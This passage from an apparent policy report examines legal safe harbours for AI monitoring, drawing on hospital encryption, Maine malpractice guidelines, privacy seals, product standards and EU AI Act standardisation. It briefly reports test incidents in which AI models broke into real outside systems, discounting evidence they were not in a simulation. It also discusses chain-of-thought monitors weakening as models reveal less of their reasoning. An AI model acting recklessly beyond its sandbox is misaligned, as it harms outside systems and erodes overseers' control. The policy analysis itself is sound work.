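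Another way to reduce the load is for the system to withhold its output when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) finds that this limits the damage from over-reliance but leads reviewers to miss more problems (false negatives). In a screening programme, those missed problems could outweigh the benefit.

Once a system is in use, the easiest evidence of monitoring to collect is how often reviewers override it. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but the rate alone can mislead. Suppose a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and two reviewers each override it 30 times. The first overrides only errors, so ten remain. The second overrides cases at random, which corrects about one error and spoils about 29 good decisions, so about 68 errors remain. The second reviewer would meet any statutory minimum rate that the first met, and a careless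 firm would soon learn to produce such numbers. An auditor therefore has to have someone else decide a sample of cases afresh, including cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system.

Audits also need repeating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool when it was new and then drifted back towards their old habits. A test soon after the tool was introduced would have given a misleading picture of its later use. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions about company emissions data, found that reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their success better than age or other demographic factors did. Those attitudes can change as people get used to a tool, and training certificates don't record them.

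### The configuration as described and as run

Testing reviewers helps only if the system runs as its documents describe. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

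On paper, Anthropic's tests ran in a simulation and had a responsible party with the power to stop them, so an inspector who read only the test plan would have had little to object to. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the fault. Such checks matter more as newer models become harder to monitor, because there may be less other evidence of a problem.

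A safe harbour could therefore depend on the configuration running at the time of the harm, and require the firm to record its settings automatically and test them after every change. But a firm would then lose its protection through an innocent mistake, which might discourage it from looking for mistakes. A drafter could reduce this problem by borrowing from Colorado's repealed defence, which protected firms that found and cured their own violations.

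### Inspecting a hospital's triage tool

In this fictional example, the emergency department of a Dutch hospital uses software that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The nurse accepts or changes the suggestion. The year is 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for emergency triage systems apply. The supplier that hosts the software is the provider under the Act, and the hospital is the deployer. The table applies the five features of monitored use first to the hospital's documents and then to what an inspector finds.

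| Feature | What the documents describe | What the inspector does | What the inspector finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | A named consultant is in charge of the tool | Asks the night shift whom to call | Nobody on the night shift knows | Partial |
| Logs | The supplier keeps every suggestion and every nurse's decision for six months | Requests the records of 20 patients from five weeks ago | All 20 suggestions are there, but six of the nurses' decisions are missing since an update | Fail |
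| Detection | Nurses check every suggestion, and a manager reviews the override rate each month | Plants 40 wrong suggestions in a training copy | Nurses catch 16 of 20 in quiet conditions and 8 of 20 under a busy evening's workload | Fail |
| Intervention or withdrawal | A senior doctor can switch the tool off | Orders a drill without notice | The department is working from its paper protocol in four minutes | Pass |
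| Reporting | The hospital reports serious incidents to the supplier and the authority | Compares patient complaints with the reports sent | The hospital reported one of two serious incidents | Fail |

The documents alone would have passed on all five features. Some of the failures might not break the AI Act. Article 12 does not explicitly require this kind of system to log the nurse's decision. Article 14 requires a design that lets nurses override the tool, but it does not set a share of errors they must catch. The unreported incident is a clearer breach, because Article 26 requires the deployer to report serious incidents.

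The inspector still has to decide whether the tool should stay in use. Suppose the department sees 200 patients a day and the tool is wrong about 5% of them, or ten. If the nurses catch 60% of the errors, as they did overall in the test, and accept every correct suggestion, four patients a day get the wrong level of urgency. If nurses without the tool misjudged 8%, or 16 patients a day, according to the hospital's older records, switching it off would do more harm than good. The inspector could instead let the hospital keep the tool but withhold legal protection until a second nurse checks suggestions on busy evenings and the night shift knows whom to call. The hospital can make both changes itself, but only the supplier can repair the logs.

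## Evidence on whether safe harbours move behaviour

An inspector who withholds legal protection until a hospital fixes its triage tool assumes that the hospital values the protection enough to make the changes. Legislators have relied on similar assumptions in data security and medicine since the 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results.

A safe harbour also rewards firms that already met its conditions, so counting the firms that qualify is a poor measure of its effect. Measuring the effect requires data on what the firms did before the law and what similar firms did where no such law applied, and few studies have both.

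| Field | What people had to do | What they got | How researchers studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data in US hospitals, 2005–2008 | Encrypt the data | No duty to notify patients of a breach | Compared hospitals before and after the laws, in states with and without the full exemption |
| Medicine in Maine, from 1992 | Follow listed guidelines | Affirmative defence to malpractice claims | Surveyed doctors and compared medical records with those in two neighbouring states |
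| Medicine in Oregon | Follow guidelines | Hypothetical safe harbour | Asked how old claims would have ended |
| Privacy seals on websites | Pass a certifier's review | A seal to show customers | Compared sites with and without the seal at one point in time |

### Encryption in American hospitals

Most American states require organisations to tell people when their personal data has leaked. By the end of 2008, about half the states exempted encrypted data even if the thief had obtained the key. Other states kept the duty to notify when the key was compromised, or had no explicit exemption.

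In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) used these differences to test whether the exemption led hospitals to encrypt. They followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. A yearly industry survey showed which hospitals used encryption, and a volunteer group's database listed data losses that had become public.

The exemption changed behaviour. In states that granted it in full, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after. In states whose breach laws did not, the share rose only from 50% to 54%. With controls for hospitals' size, finances and other characteristics, the full exemption raised the chance that a hospital used encryption by about 11 percentage points.

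Miller and Tucker also looked at states that had the exemption but left hospitals out of their breach laws, so the exemption was worth nothing to those hospitals. Encryption there grew no faster than in states without one, which suggests that hospitals elsewhere were responding to the exemption. Some of the rise may still be catching up, because hospitals in the exempting states started 12 points behind the others and ended two points behind. This comparison only partly rules that out, because its hospitals started at 47% and had less catching up to do.

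Encryption did not reduce the number of publicised data losses. In an average year 1.9% of hospitals had one. The chance was about 0.4 percentage points higher at hospitals that encrypted, and about 1.5 points higher in a model that isolated the encryption prompted by the exemption. The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by staff. Miller and Tucker speculate that employees take less care of a laptop they believe is safe, and that managers who have bought encryption neglect controls on who can open the files. In 2006, a thief stole a laptop holding the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse who had kept the username and password with it.

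They suggest that the effect may be larger for hospitals that encrypted because of the law, since a hospital that wants the legal benefit may encrypt less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its data. The full exemption did not depend on how widely a hospital used encryption or how well it guarded the keys. The earlier model predicts this result when a law rewards having a safeguard and nobody checks that it works.

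The two estimates imply that, among 1,000 hospitals, the exemption would lead about 110 more to encrypt, and one or two more each year would make the news for losing data, in addition to about 19 that would have anyway. Harm to patients may still have fallen, because a thief without the password cannot read an encrypted disk, but Miller and Tucker counted only losses, not their effects on patients. The size of the effect is also uncertain because they had only about 330 publicised losses over four years. Breach laws could have made losses easier for the volunteers to find, but the result held when Miller and Tucker left out the 39 cases that came from official state lists.

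The exemption's direct financial reward was small. Laws with a full exemption capped a firm's required spending on notices at $232,000 on average. At a 1.9% yearly chance of a publicised loss, the exemption would save a hospital about $4,400 a year in expected notice costs. Hospitals probably cared more about avoiding the embarrassment of writing to thousands of patients. The exemption did not reliably prevent lawsuits. News reports mentioned a lawsuit by patients in nine of the cases, and all nine hospitals used encryption.

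### Ohio's wider condition

Miller and Tucker concluded that a law should not reward encryption alone, and that policy should also cover staff training, manual procedures and access control. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act comes closer to this. It gives businesses that maintain a cybersecurity programme meeting recognised industry standards an affirmative defence to certain data-breach lawsuits, according to the law firm Jones Day (2018). Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, although Connecticut's protects firms only from punitive damages.

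No study comparable to the hospital one seems to have measured the Ohio law's effect, and such a study would be hard to do. An annual survey can record whether a hospital uses encryption, but outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a whole security programme. The defence appears in court records only when a firm suffers a breach, is sued, and pleads the defence. If it rarely appears there, it may be discouraging people from suing, or lawyers may think it useless. Because the state laws took effect at different times, a researcher could at least compare similar firms in different states.

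### Doctors who followed guidelines

Maine ran the longest American test of this kind of defence in medicine. From January 1992, doctors in anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology could defend a malpractice claim by proving that they had followed one of about 20 guidelines, such as the one on when an accident victim needs a neck X-ray. Legislators hoped doctors would stop ordering tests merely to protect themselves in court. A patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence unless the doctor had raised the guideline first.

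Most eligible doctors joined. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that participation ranged from 87% among radiologists to 92% among emergency physicians. Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, give a wider range of 58% to 90%. Many doctors had to change little to join. In a survey, the most common reason doctors gave for joining was that the guidelines were reasonable or good medicine and required no change in practice (15%), just ahead of reducing the risk of malpractice suits (13%).

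Mello and Kachalia describe a federal evaluation that compared obstetric practice in Maine with practice in Vermont and New Hampshire, from five years before the programme to four years after it began. Caesarean sections became less common among Maine's participating doctors, but they fell by a similar or greater amount in the comparison groups. A study of Maine alone could easily have credited the programme with the whole decline. Participants did improve more than the others at following the guidelines for managing a baby's distress during labour, but nobody checked whether births went better as a result.

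Only one in five doctors told the evaluators that the programme had changed their practice, and many reported that they had already been following the guidelines. In 1993 GAO interviewed a handful of doctors whom the state licensing board had named, and some described changes. One anaesthetist felt able to tell surgeons that certain preoperative tests were unnecessary. Another doctor reported that the guidelines had persuaded hospital administrators to buy the technology needed to follow them.

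Participating doctors also recorded their compliance more often than others did. A doctor who wants to use the defence has to prove compliance from the patient's record, so the programme gave doctors a reason to document it. This may be the most useful result for anyone who wants more logging of AI systems, although a doctor or a firm can improve the paperwork without changing anything else.

Maine's guideline defence hardly ever reached a court. The guidelines covered an estimated 3–4% of the state's medical practice, and five years into the programme insurers had reported only one claim in which a participating doctor relied on a guideline. Defence lawyers had been sceptical from the start. Some worried that patients would eventually be able to use the guidelines against doctors, and one predicted "check-list litigation". Lawyers and insurers largely decided how to fight a case, so a protection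 that appealed to doctors could still go unused. The programme lapsed around 2000.

From 1994 to 1998, Florida tried a narrower defence, for doctors who followed guidelines on caesarean sections. Only 20% of obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 the evaluators knew of no case in which a doctor had used it. The defence was similarly strong in both states, so its strength does not seem to explain the difference in take-up. Maine had given doctors two-thirds of the seats on the committees that chose the guidelines, and it was small enough for the emergency medicine committee to contact every emergency physician in the state.

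Malpractice claims in Oregon help explain why such a defence may matter so little in court. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) reviewed 266 claims from 2002 to 2009 and found that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1% of them. Mello and Kachalia, who report a larger sample of 907 claims from the same project, give two reasons. Guidelines applied to only about 15% of the claims, and doctors who had followed one usually won anyway.

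For every 1,000 claims, then, a guideline would apply to about 150. Doctors would have followed it in about half of those, and the safe harbour would change the outcome of fewer than ten. Courts already accepted guidelines as evidence of care, the lowest grade of protection, and this gave doctors most of the benefit a safe harbour would have. The earlier model assumed that a firm faced the same liability for an accident with or without precautions. Where courts already treat careful people more leniently, a formal safe harbour has less liability left to remove, and the model overstates its value.

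In about 4.5% of the same claims, following a guideline might have prevented the injury, for example by giving a patient at high risk of blood clots the right medicine. That is several times the number of lawsuits whose outcome the safe harbour would have changed. But a review of old claims cannot show whether legal protection would have made doctors more careful, because it takes their behaviour as given.

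A safe harbour cannot do much to change behaviour if its intended users doubt that it will protect them, even if a court would honour it. Only 38% of the Maine doctors thought the programme had reduced their malpractice risk. *Defensive Medicine*, a later medical review, cites survey evidence that doctors do not trust guidelines to protect them legally.

### Privacy seals on websites

A privacy seal offers a website the trust of customers instead of protection from lawsuits. The site applies to a certifier, pays a fee and displays the seal if it passes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

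A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this for TRUSTe, the best-known seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's summary of the study, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*.

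Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A site that plans to sell its visitors' details gains more from a seal than an honest shop with a good reputation, so it is keener to apply. A strict certifier would turn such a site away, but TRUSTe relied mostly on users' complaints and the sites' own declarations. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years, and of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, it concluded that none required a site to change anything. The sites also paid TRUSTe, so each refusal cost it money.

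TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had had to change something first. These figures are compatible with Edelman's. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and a test address signed up there received 485 emails a week from many senders. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could pass a review of the policy while doing what most visitors would object to.

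The study has limits. SiteAdvisor did not test for the same things as TRUSTe, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The comparison also covers only one period, so it shows which sites held the seal but not whether certification made any site better or worse. Edelman found that a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did give some positive information about the sites that held it, which suggests that the weakness lay more in TRUSTe's checks than in the idea of a seal.

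Under American law, a website that follows the guidelines of an FTC-approved programme counts as complying with the children's privacy rule. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which ran one of these programmes, had skipped its promised annual review of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The allegation covered TRUSTe's privacy seals in general, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. In 2021 another approved programme, run by Aristotle International, left the scheme after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members adequately. Both cases are evidence that certifiers failed to check their members, but neither shows how well the certified sites treated children's data.

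### Permission to look away from the road

A Level 3 system lets the driver look away from the road, while Level 2 is driver assistance. Carmakers can sell both in Germany, but only Level 3 gives the driver a legal benefit.

Mercedes-Benz started selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, and BMW followed with one in 2024. Both at first worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025, still well below what the UN rules allow. In January 2026 it presented a revised S-Class, the model that had introduced the system, without Drive Pilot, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. The company was meanwhile promoting a Level 2 system that also handles city streets.

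This looks like a narrow approved configuration losing customers to a looser one. If a driver spends half an hour a day on a motorway, five minutes of it in a jam, Level 3 lets them stop watching the road for those five minutes, while Level 2 helps them for the whole journey. But a carmaker's product decision is weaker evidence than a count of drivers, because it may also reflect the expense of the extra sensors and backup systems that Level 3 needs. A better test would compare how many hours owners of the same model spent in each mode. The looser option is still monitored, since the car checks that a Level 2 driver is paying attention.

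### Moving firms or rewarding the compliant

The hospital study gives a rough estimate of how much of the reward went to organisations that did not need it. After the laws passed, about 520 of every 1,000 hospitals in the exempting states used encryption. If the exemption accounts for 110 of these, the other 410, nearly four in five, would have encrypted anyway. In Maine, four in five doctors reported no change in their practice. The match is partly luck, since one figure comes from a statistical model and the other from a survey, but in both cases a minority changed their behaviour.

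Rewarding the majority usually leaves someone else worse off. The 410 hospitals no longer had to notify patients when they lost encrypted data, even if the thief also had the password, so their patients lost a warning without gaining any extra encryption. A narrower exemption, which some states chose, lapsed if the key was compromised and would have kept the warning for the patients who most needed it. Encryption also rose in the states without the full exemption, but by much less, so legislators may have to accept a smaller increase in encryption in exchange for a safer rule.

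The size of a legal protection is a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. Saving hospitals the expense of sending letters to patients seems to have changed behaviour more than giving doctors a full defence to malpractice claims, though the defence sounds far more valuable. A hospital that loses unencrypted data must send notices, so it can be fairly sure that encryption will save it that expense. A doctor who follows a guideline benefits only if a patient later sues, the guideline fits the case, the lawyer agrees to use it, and the doctor would otherwise have lost. The two programmes differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only a reason to test whether the certainty of a protection matters more than its size.

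People also did what the rule rewarded, and often little else. Hospitals installed encryption but kept losing laptops. Maine's doctors improved their records but performed caesareans at much the same rate as their neighbours. A law that protected AI firms for keeping logs would probably lead them to keep logs, but whether anyone searched those logs would depend on a separate condition and on somebody testing whether firms met it.

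### Direct evidence on AI

Most legal protections for AI are too new to provide a comparable test. Colorado repealed its defence before any firm could use it, the Texas defence is less than a year old, and the EU duties covered by the first harmonised standard do not apply yet.

Utah's law on mental health chatbots is the most promising place to look for evidence, because a supplier has to file its safety policy with the state to qualify for the safe harbour. A researcher could count the filings, compare each policy with what the supplier did before 2025, and check whether chatbots without a filing respond differently to a user in crisis. Finding a comparison group is difficult because a supplier usually sells one product across the whole country. If Utah's law leads a supplier to add monitoring, users in Nevada get it too, and comparing the two states would show no effect.

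The main problem for the EU is timing. An authority that wants to know whether the AI Act's presumption leads providers to monitor better would have to record, before December 2027, which of them already keep usable logs and act on them. After that date, it will not be able to tell providers that changed because of the law from those that were already doing so. *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) shows how poor records can prevent an evaluation. GAO could not establish whether Maine's guidelines had reduced unnecessary tests, because the state's main insurer held its claims in six incompatible systems and doctors had recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently.

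## Whether presumptions keep outdated safety practice in place, and how laws update them

AI practice can change within months, so a presumption may hold firms to methods that have stopped working. Older product rules have done this in three ways. Some forbid every design except the listed one. Some certify only a single version of a product, so a maker that repairs a fault loses its certificate. Others reward makers for passing a test but not for going beyond it. These problems need different remedies, and presumptions are more prone to some of them than to others.

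### Headlamps that American rules did not allow

From 1940, American states accepted only one headlamp system, a pair of round sealed units seven inches across, each with its lens, reflector and filament in a single piece. This was a good design for its time, because sealing kept out the damp and dirt that dulled the reflectors of older lamps, and any garage could stock the standard replacement. But the rule specified the lamp itself instead of how much light had to reach the road.

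European makers were selling halogen lamps with replaceable bulbs in the 1960s. American regulators allowed four smaller headlamps in 1957 and rectangular ones in the mid-1970s, but cars still had to use sealed units, which a federal standard required from 1968. Ford petitioned for replaceable bulbs in 1981, and the road safety agency NHTSA agreed in 1983, 43 years after the states had standardized the sealed design.

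The same federal standard later blocked adaptive beams, which keep the full beam on but dim the part that would dazzle another driver. The standard set separate requirements for upper and lower beams, and a lamp that mixed the two fitted neither category. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013, NHTSA proposed one in 2018, Congress in 2021 ordered the agency to finish the rule, and the final version came out in February 2022. By then, cars in Europe had used such lamps for about a decade. The American test differed from the European one, so makers could not simply sell the same lamps in the United States.

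A presumption cannot block a design outright, because firms may still use another method. For a small firm, though, the cost of proving that the other method works could have nearly the same effect as a ban.

### Certificates that a security fix invalidates

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use modules that an approved laboratory has tested and the government has validated. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that when a vendor repairs a validated module, the original version keeps its validation but the repaired version has none, because nobody has tested the new code.

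An agency that learns of a security flaw in its encryption software has to choose between a certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. NIST strongly recommends the repaired version but leaves the decision to the agency, because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

Getting the certificate back was so slow that vendors and the programme spent two years designing a faster route. The faster route opened in May 2018 and covers flaws on the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). NIST waives its fee, the laboratory repeats only the relevant tests, and the certificate keeps its old expiry date, according to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) from atsec, a company that tests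 modules. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts change, the vendor needs what amounts to a new validation.

The faster route has not solved the problem. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, counts 415 modules validated under the current version of the standard, of which 324 (78%) showed no recorded public update after validation. The figure measures how rarely certified code changes, but it doesn't measure how much of that code is unsafe, because some of the modules may have needed no repair.

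Vendors have also worked around the certificate. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offered one package exactly as it had gone to NIST, without later security fixes, and another with the fixes. In *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, Canonical announces that it is dropping the package without fixes. The guidance, from the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, distinguishes an "update stream", with the latest fixes whatever their validation status, from a stream of validated versions.

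This problem would arise more often if an AI system needed a certificate for each exact version, because providers change hosted models frequently. The AI Act tries to avoid it by requiring a new assessment only after a "substantial modification".

### Cars strengthened on one side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that car insurers fund, added a crash test. A car hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front end, on the driver's side. The institute publishes ratings and gives awards that carmakers use in advertising. Many cars did badly at first, and makers strengthened the cars' structures.

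Four years later the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating for the passenger's side, while three would have earned the second-best, two the third and one the worst. Some makers had visibly reinforced only the side that the institute rated. From the 2018 awards onwards, a car needed a decent passenger-side result to win the highest award.

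Like a legal presumption, a crash rating rewards makers for a result on a published test. The rating did not stop makers from strengthening both sides, and one did. The institute responded by extending the test, which it could do quickly because it answers to no legislature. This is the kind of stalling that presumptions are most likely to cause, since a protected firm has less reason to improve once it meets the standard. An example from law is the hospitals that encrypted their data and kept losing laptops.

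### A faster procedure for AI standards

Whether presumptions keep outdated AI safety practice in place depends partly on how good the first standards are and how soon better ones replace them. National standards bodies normally vote and comment on a draft European standard during a public enquiry. The drafters then deal with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.

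In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, an AI standard that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote. The committee leaves the comments for the next version and starts work on it as soon as the first is out. The boards also asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. Each draft still goes to its working group for final comments and then to public enquiry.

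The law firm CMS reports that supporters think the measures balance urgency with transparency, while critics say that a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weaken consensus. Drafters inside the system also warned of serious harm to standardisation.

The shortcut could also keep a known mistake in force. Suppose a commenter shows during the enquiry that a required monitoring test does not work, but enough countries vote yes anyway. The committee publishes the text with the faulty test, and if the Commission cites it, firms that run the test gain a presumption that lasts until the next version has gone through the same process. The Commission could refuse to cite the faulty clause, so keeping the mistake out of the presumption would depend heavily on its review.

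According to ETUC, the boards also stopped registering AI proposals that did not directly serve the Commission's request on 30 September 2025. They will not resume until the enquiries on the requested standards end and the drafters have dealt with the comments. The pause frees experts for the urgent work, but anyone proposing a separate standard for a newly discovered method has to wait.

No AI Act standard appears to have used the shortcut, which skips the formal vote, by early December 2026. The first candidate was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and closed at the end of January. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and the share of the population they represent. It drew 1,288 comments. The editor prepared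 a response to them, and the drafters scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for disputed points. The national bodies then held the formal vote. By voting no at the enquiry, they got their objections considered before publication, whereas a yes would have deferred them to the next version.

Another standard, on the skills of AI ethicists, did pass its enquiry. But its drafters were still settling the comments in February 2026, a step the shortcut would have let them skip. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, lists both this standard and EN 18286 as published in 2026.

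The next candidates are the drafts on risk management and logging, which went out for enquiry in May 2026. In Germany the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft until 11 November. If either draft passes, it may be the first to take the shorter route.

The catalogue entry for CEN's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the presumption for logging will take effect around the start of September 2027, three months before the duties begin. A standard on human oversight will probably come later. In February 2026 the logging draft was also supposed to cover transparency and human oversight, but by May it covered only logging.

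### What a presumption based on 2025 monitoring would protect

While the standards bodies were working on these drafts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing new models before release to see how well people can monitor them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

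Suppose a legislature in 2025 had given a legal presumption to any firm that uses a second AI model to read its agent's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. That would have been reasonable, because the reasoning often revealed what the agent was trying to do. At the end of 2026, the firm could still meet every condition by running the same monitor. If the agent's reasoning revealed less by then, the monitor would catch less, but the firm would keep the same legal protection.

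In the earlier model, monitoring cost €100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €10 million liability from 2% to 1.5%, and the presumption removed 80% of the liability. If the monitor stops working, the chance of harm returns to 2%. The protected firm's expected cost is then €140,000 a year, including €40,000 in expected liability, compared with €200,000 without monitoring. The firm therefore keeps running the monitor even though it no longer reduces the chance of harm.

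Suppose a better monitor costs €150,000 and brings the chance of harm back to 1.5%. If the law protects only the old method, a firm that switches bears its full liability and pays €300,000. If the law protects any monitor that catches a set share of planted errors, the old monitor no longer qualifies. The firm then pays €200,000 without monitoring or €180,000 with the better monitor, so it switches.

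The five features of monitored use also become outdated at different rates. A named responsible party, an off switch and a duty to report incidents would have been as useful in 2026 as in 2025. Logs remain largely useful to investigators, although a log of an agent's written reasoning is less useful if the agent writes down less of it. Detection is the most likely to become outdated as models change. A legislature could write fairly durable rules for the other four features and review the detection rules much more often.

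### The case for writing standards now

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept most of the technical objections. The same model can give different answers to the same input. Small changes in the data can sharply reduce performance, so a good benchmark score may not last. Rerunning every test after each update could be prohibitively expensive. They still conclude that standards are necessary, because without them each provider would have to invent its own proof and each assessor would have to interpret evidence in different forms.

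One proposal for keeping standards from becoming outdated is to separate general requirements from numerical thresholds. General standards would set processes and the kinds of evidence a provider must keep. Each sector would have its own profile with the numbers, such as the minimum share of emergencies a triage tool must recognise. Updating the hospital profile would then not require changing the general standard. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the proposal is to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Because identical outputs are often impossible, results would count as reproducible if measured properties stayed within stated limits when a laboratory repeated the test.

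The draft on logging already works partly in this way. It requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. How much traceability it requires depends on the hazard, and where the harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause. Since these requirements do not prescribe a particular technology, they should go out of date slowly. But they leave more to the inspector's judgement, and a process requirement can reward a firm for having a procedure even if the procedure finds nothing.

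An outcome standard avoids that weakness only if somebody can measure the outcome, and the tests used to measure it can also go out of date. If a company knows which errors the inspector will plant, it can tune its monitor to those errors, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that the institute tested. Bisconti and Galisai propose regularly updating the collections of simulated threats that testers use. A law could require such updates and let the authority change the planted errors without amending the standard.

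Waiting for mature methods also has drawbacks. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Nobody knows when that will change, and the techniques that work now may become less effective. The EU has already postponed most of its high-risk requirements by at least a year, partly because the standards were late, and providers have kept selling systems without any legal pressure to adopt monitoring.

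Even crude early standards can do some good. The sealed headlamp was better than what most drivers had in 1940. The mistake was to leave that standard in place for four decades without a review date. A legislature can avoid this by deciding, when it grants a presumption, how the presumption will change.

### Seven ways to update a protection

| Tool | Who can start it | How long it takes | Products already sold |
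|---|---|---|---|
| Change plan for US medical devices | The maker | Part of the original review; planned changes then need no new one | The maker can update them within the plan |
| Article 43(4) of the AI Act | The provider | Part of the first conformity assessment | They keep their assessment after planned changes |
| Vehicle software approval | The maker | Depends on the authority, if the update affects an approved system | They receive the update after approval |
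| Objection to a cited standard | A member state or the European Parliament | No fixed limit; sometimes years | They can stay in use unless an authority finds a risk |
| Common specifications | The European Commission | No fixed limit | The Commission can allow a transition period |
| Expiry date | Nobody; it is automatic | Fixed in advance | Customers can often keep them, at their own risk |
| Protection tied to incident data | The firm, by reporting | Days | Reports can cover them too |

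In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker's answers.

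A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays could, for instance, plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it still finds an agreed share of tumours. The company could not use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease. The FDA had tried the idea before Congress acted. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Health's software, which guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

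The AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. In the United States, an official must accept the plan before the device goes on sale. Most European providers assess themselves, so often nobody outside the company will read the plan unless an authority asks for it, and a provider may be tempted to write it very broadly. The rule has not yet been tested because the high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027.

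UN Regulation 156 has covered vehicle software updates since January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. Before each release, it checks whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. A new music app can be released immediately, but a change to automated lane keeping may need the authority to extend the approval first.

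Updates to an AI model are harder to sort in this way, because one round of further training can change its behaviour on many unrelated tasks. Monitoring software is usually separate from the model, so a provider could test and replace it without changing the model. A rule for AI could therefore sort monitor updates this way and require broader tests whenever the model itself changes.

A formal objection is the EU's main tool against a cited standard that turns out to be inadequate. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also review a harmonised standard, as it would after an objection, if a national authority acts against a dangerous AI system and the Commission agrees that the fault lies in the standard.

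Updates to presumptions have been slow. In the summer of 2010, powered gates crushed two children to death in separate accidents in Britain. The British government objected to the European standards for such gates. In July 2015 the European Commission restricted the citation of one of them, so that several of its clauses on moving parts no longer gave a presumption of compliance with the law. During those five years, a manufacturer could build a gate to the standard and claim that it complied with the law. The authorities could still act against dangerous gates, but only one product at a time.

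Under Article 41 the Commission can write common specifications itself. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission may write them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not meet the request or protect fundamental rights well enough. It must also find that no suitable harmonised standard has been cited in the Official Journal or is likely to be soon. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines on AI, so at least one of these conditions seems to have been met in 2025.

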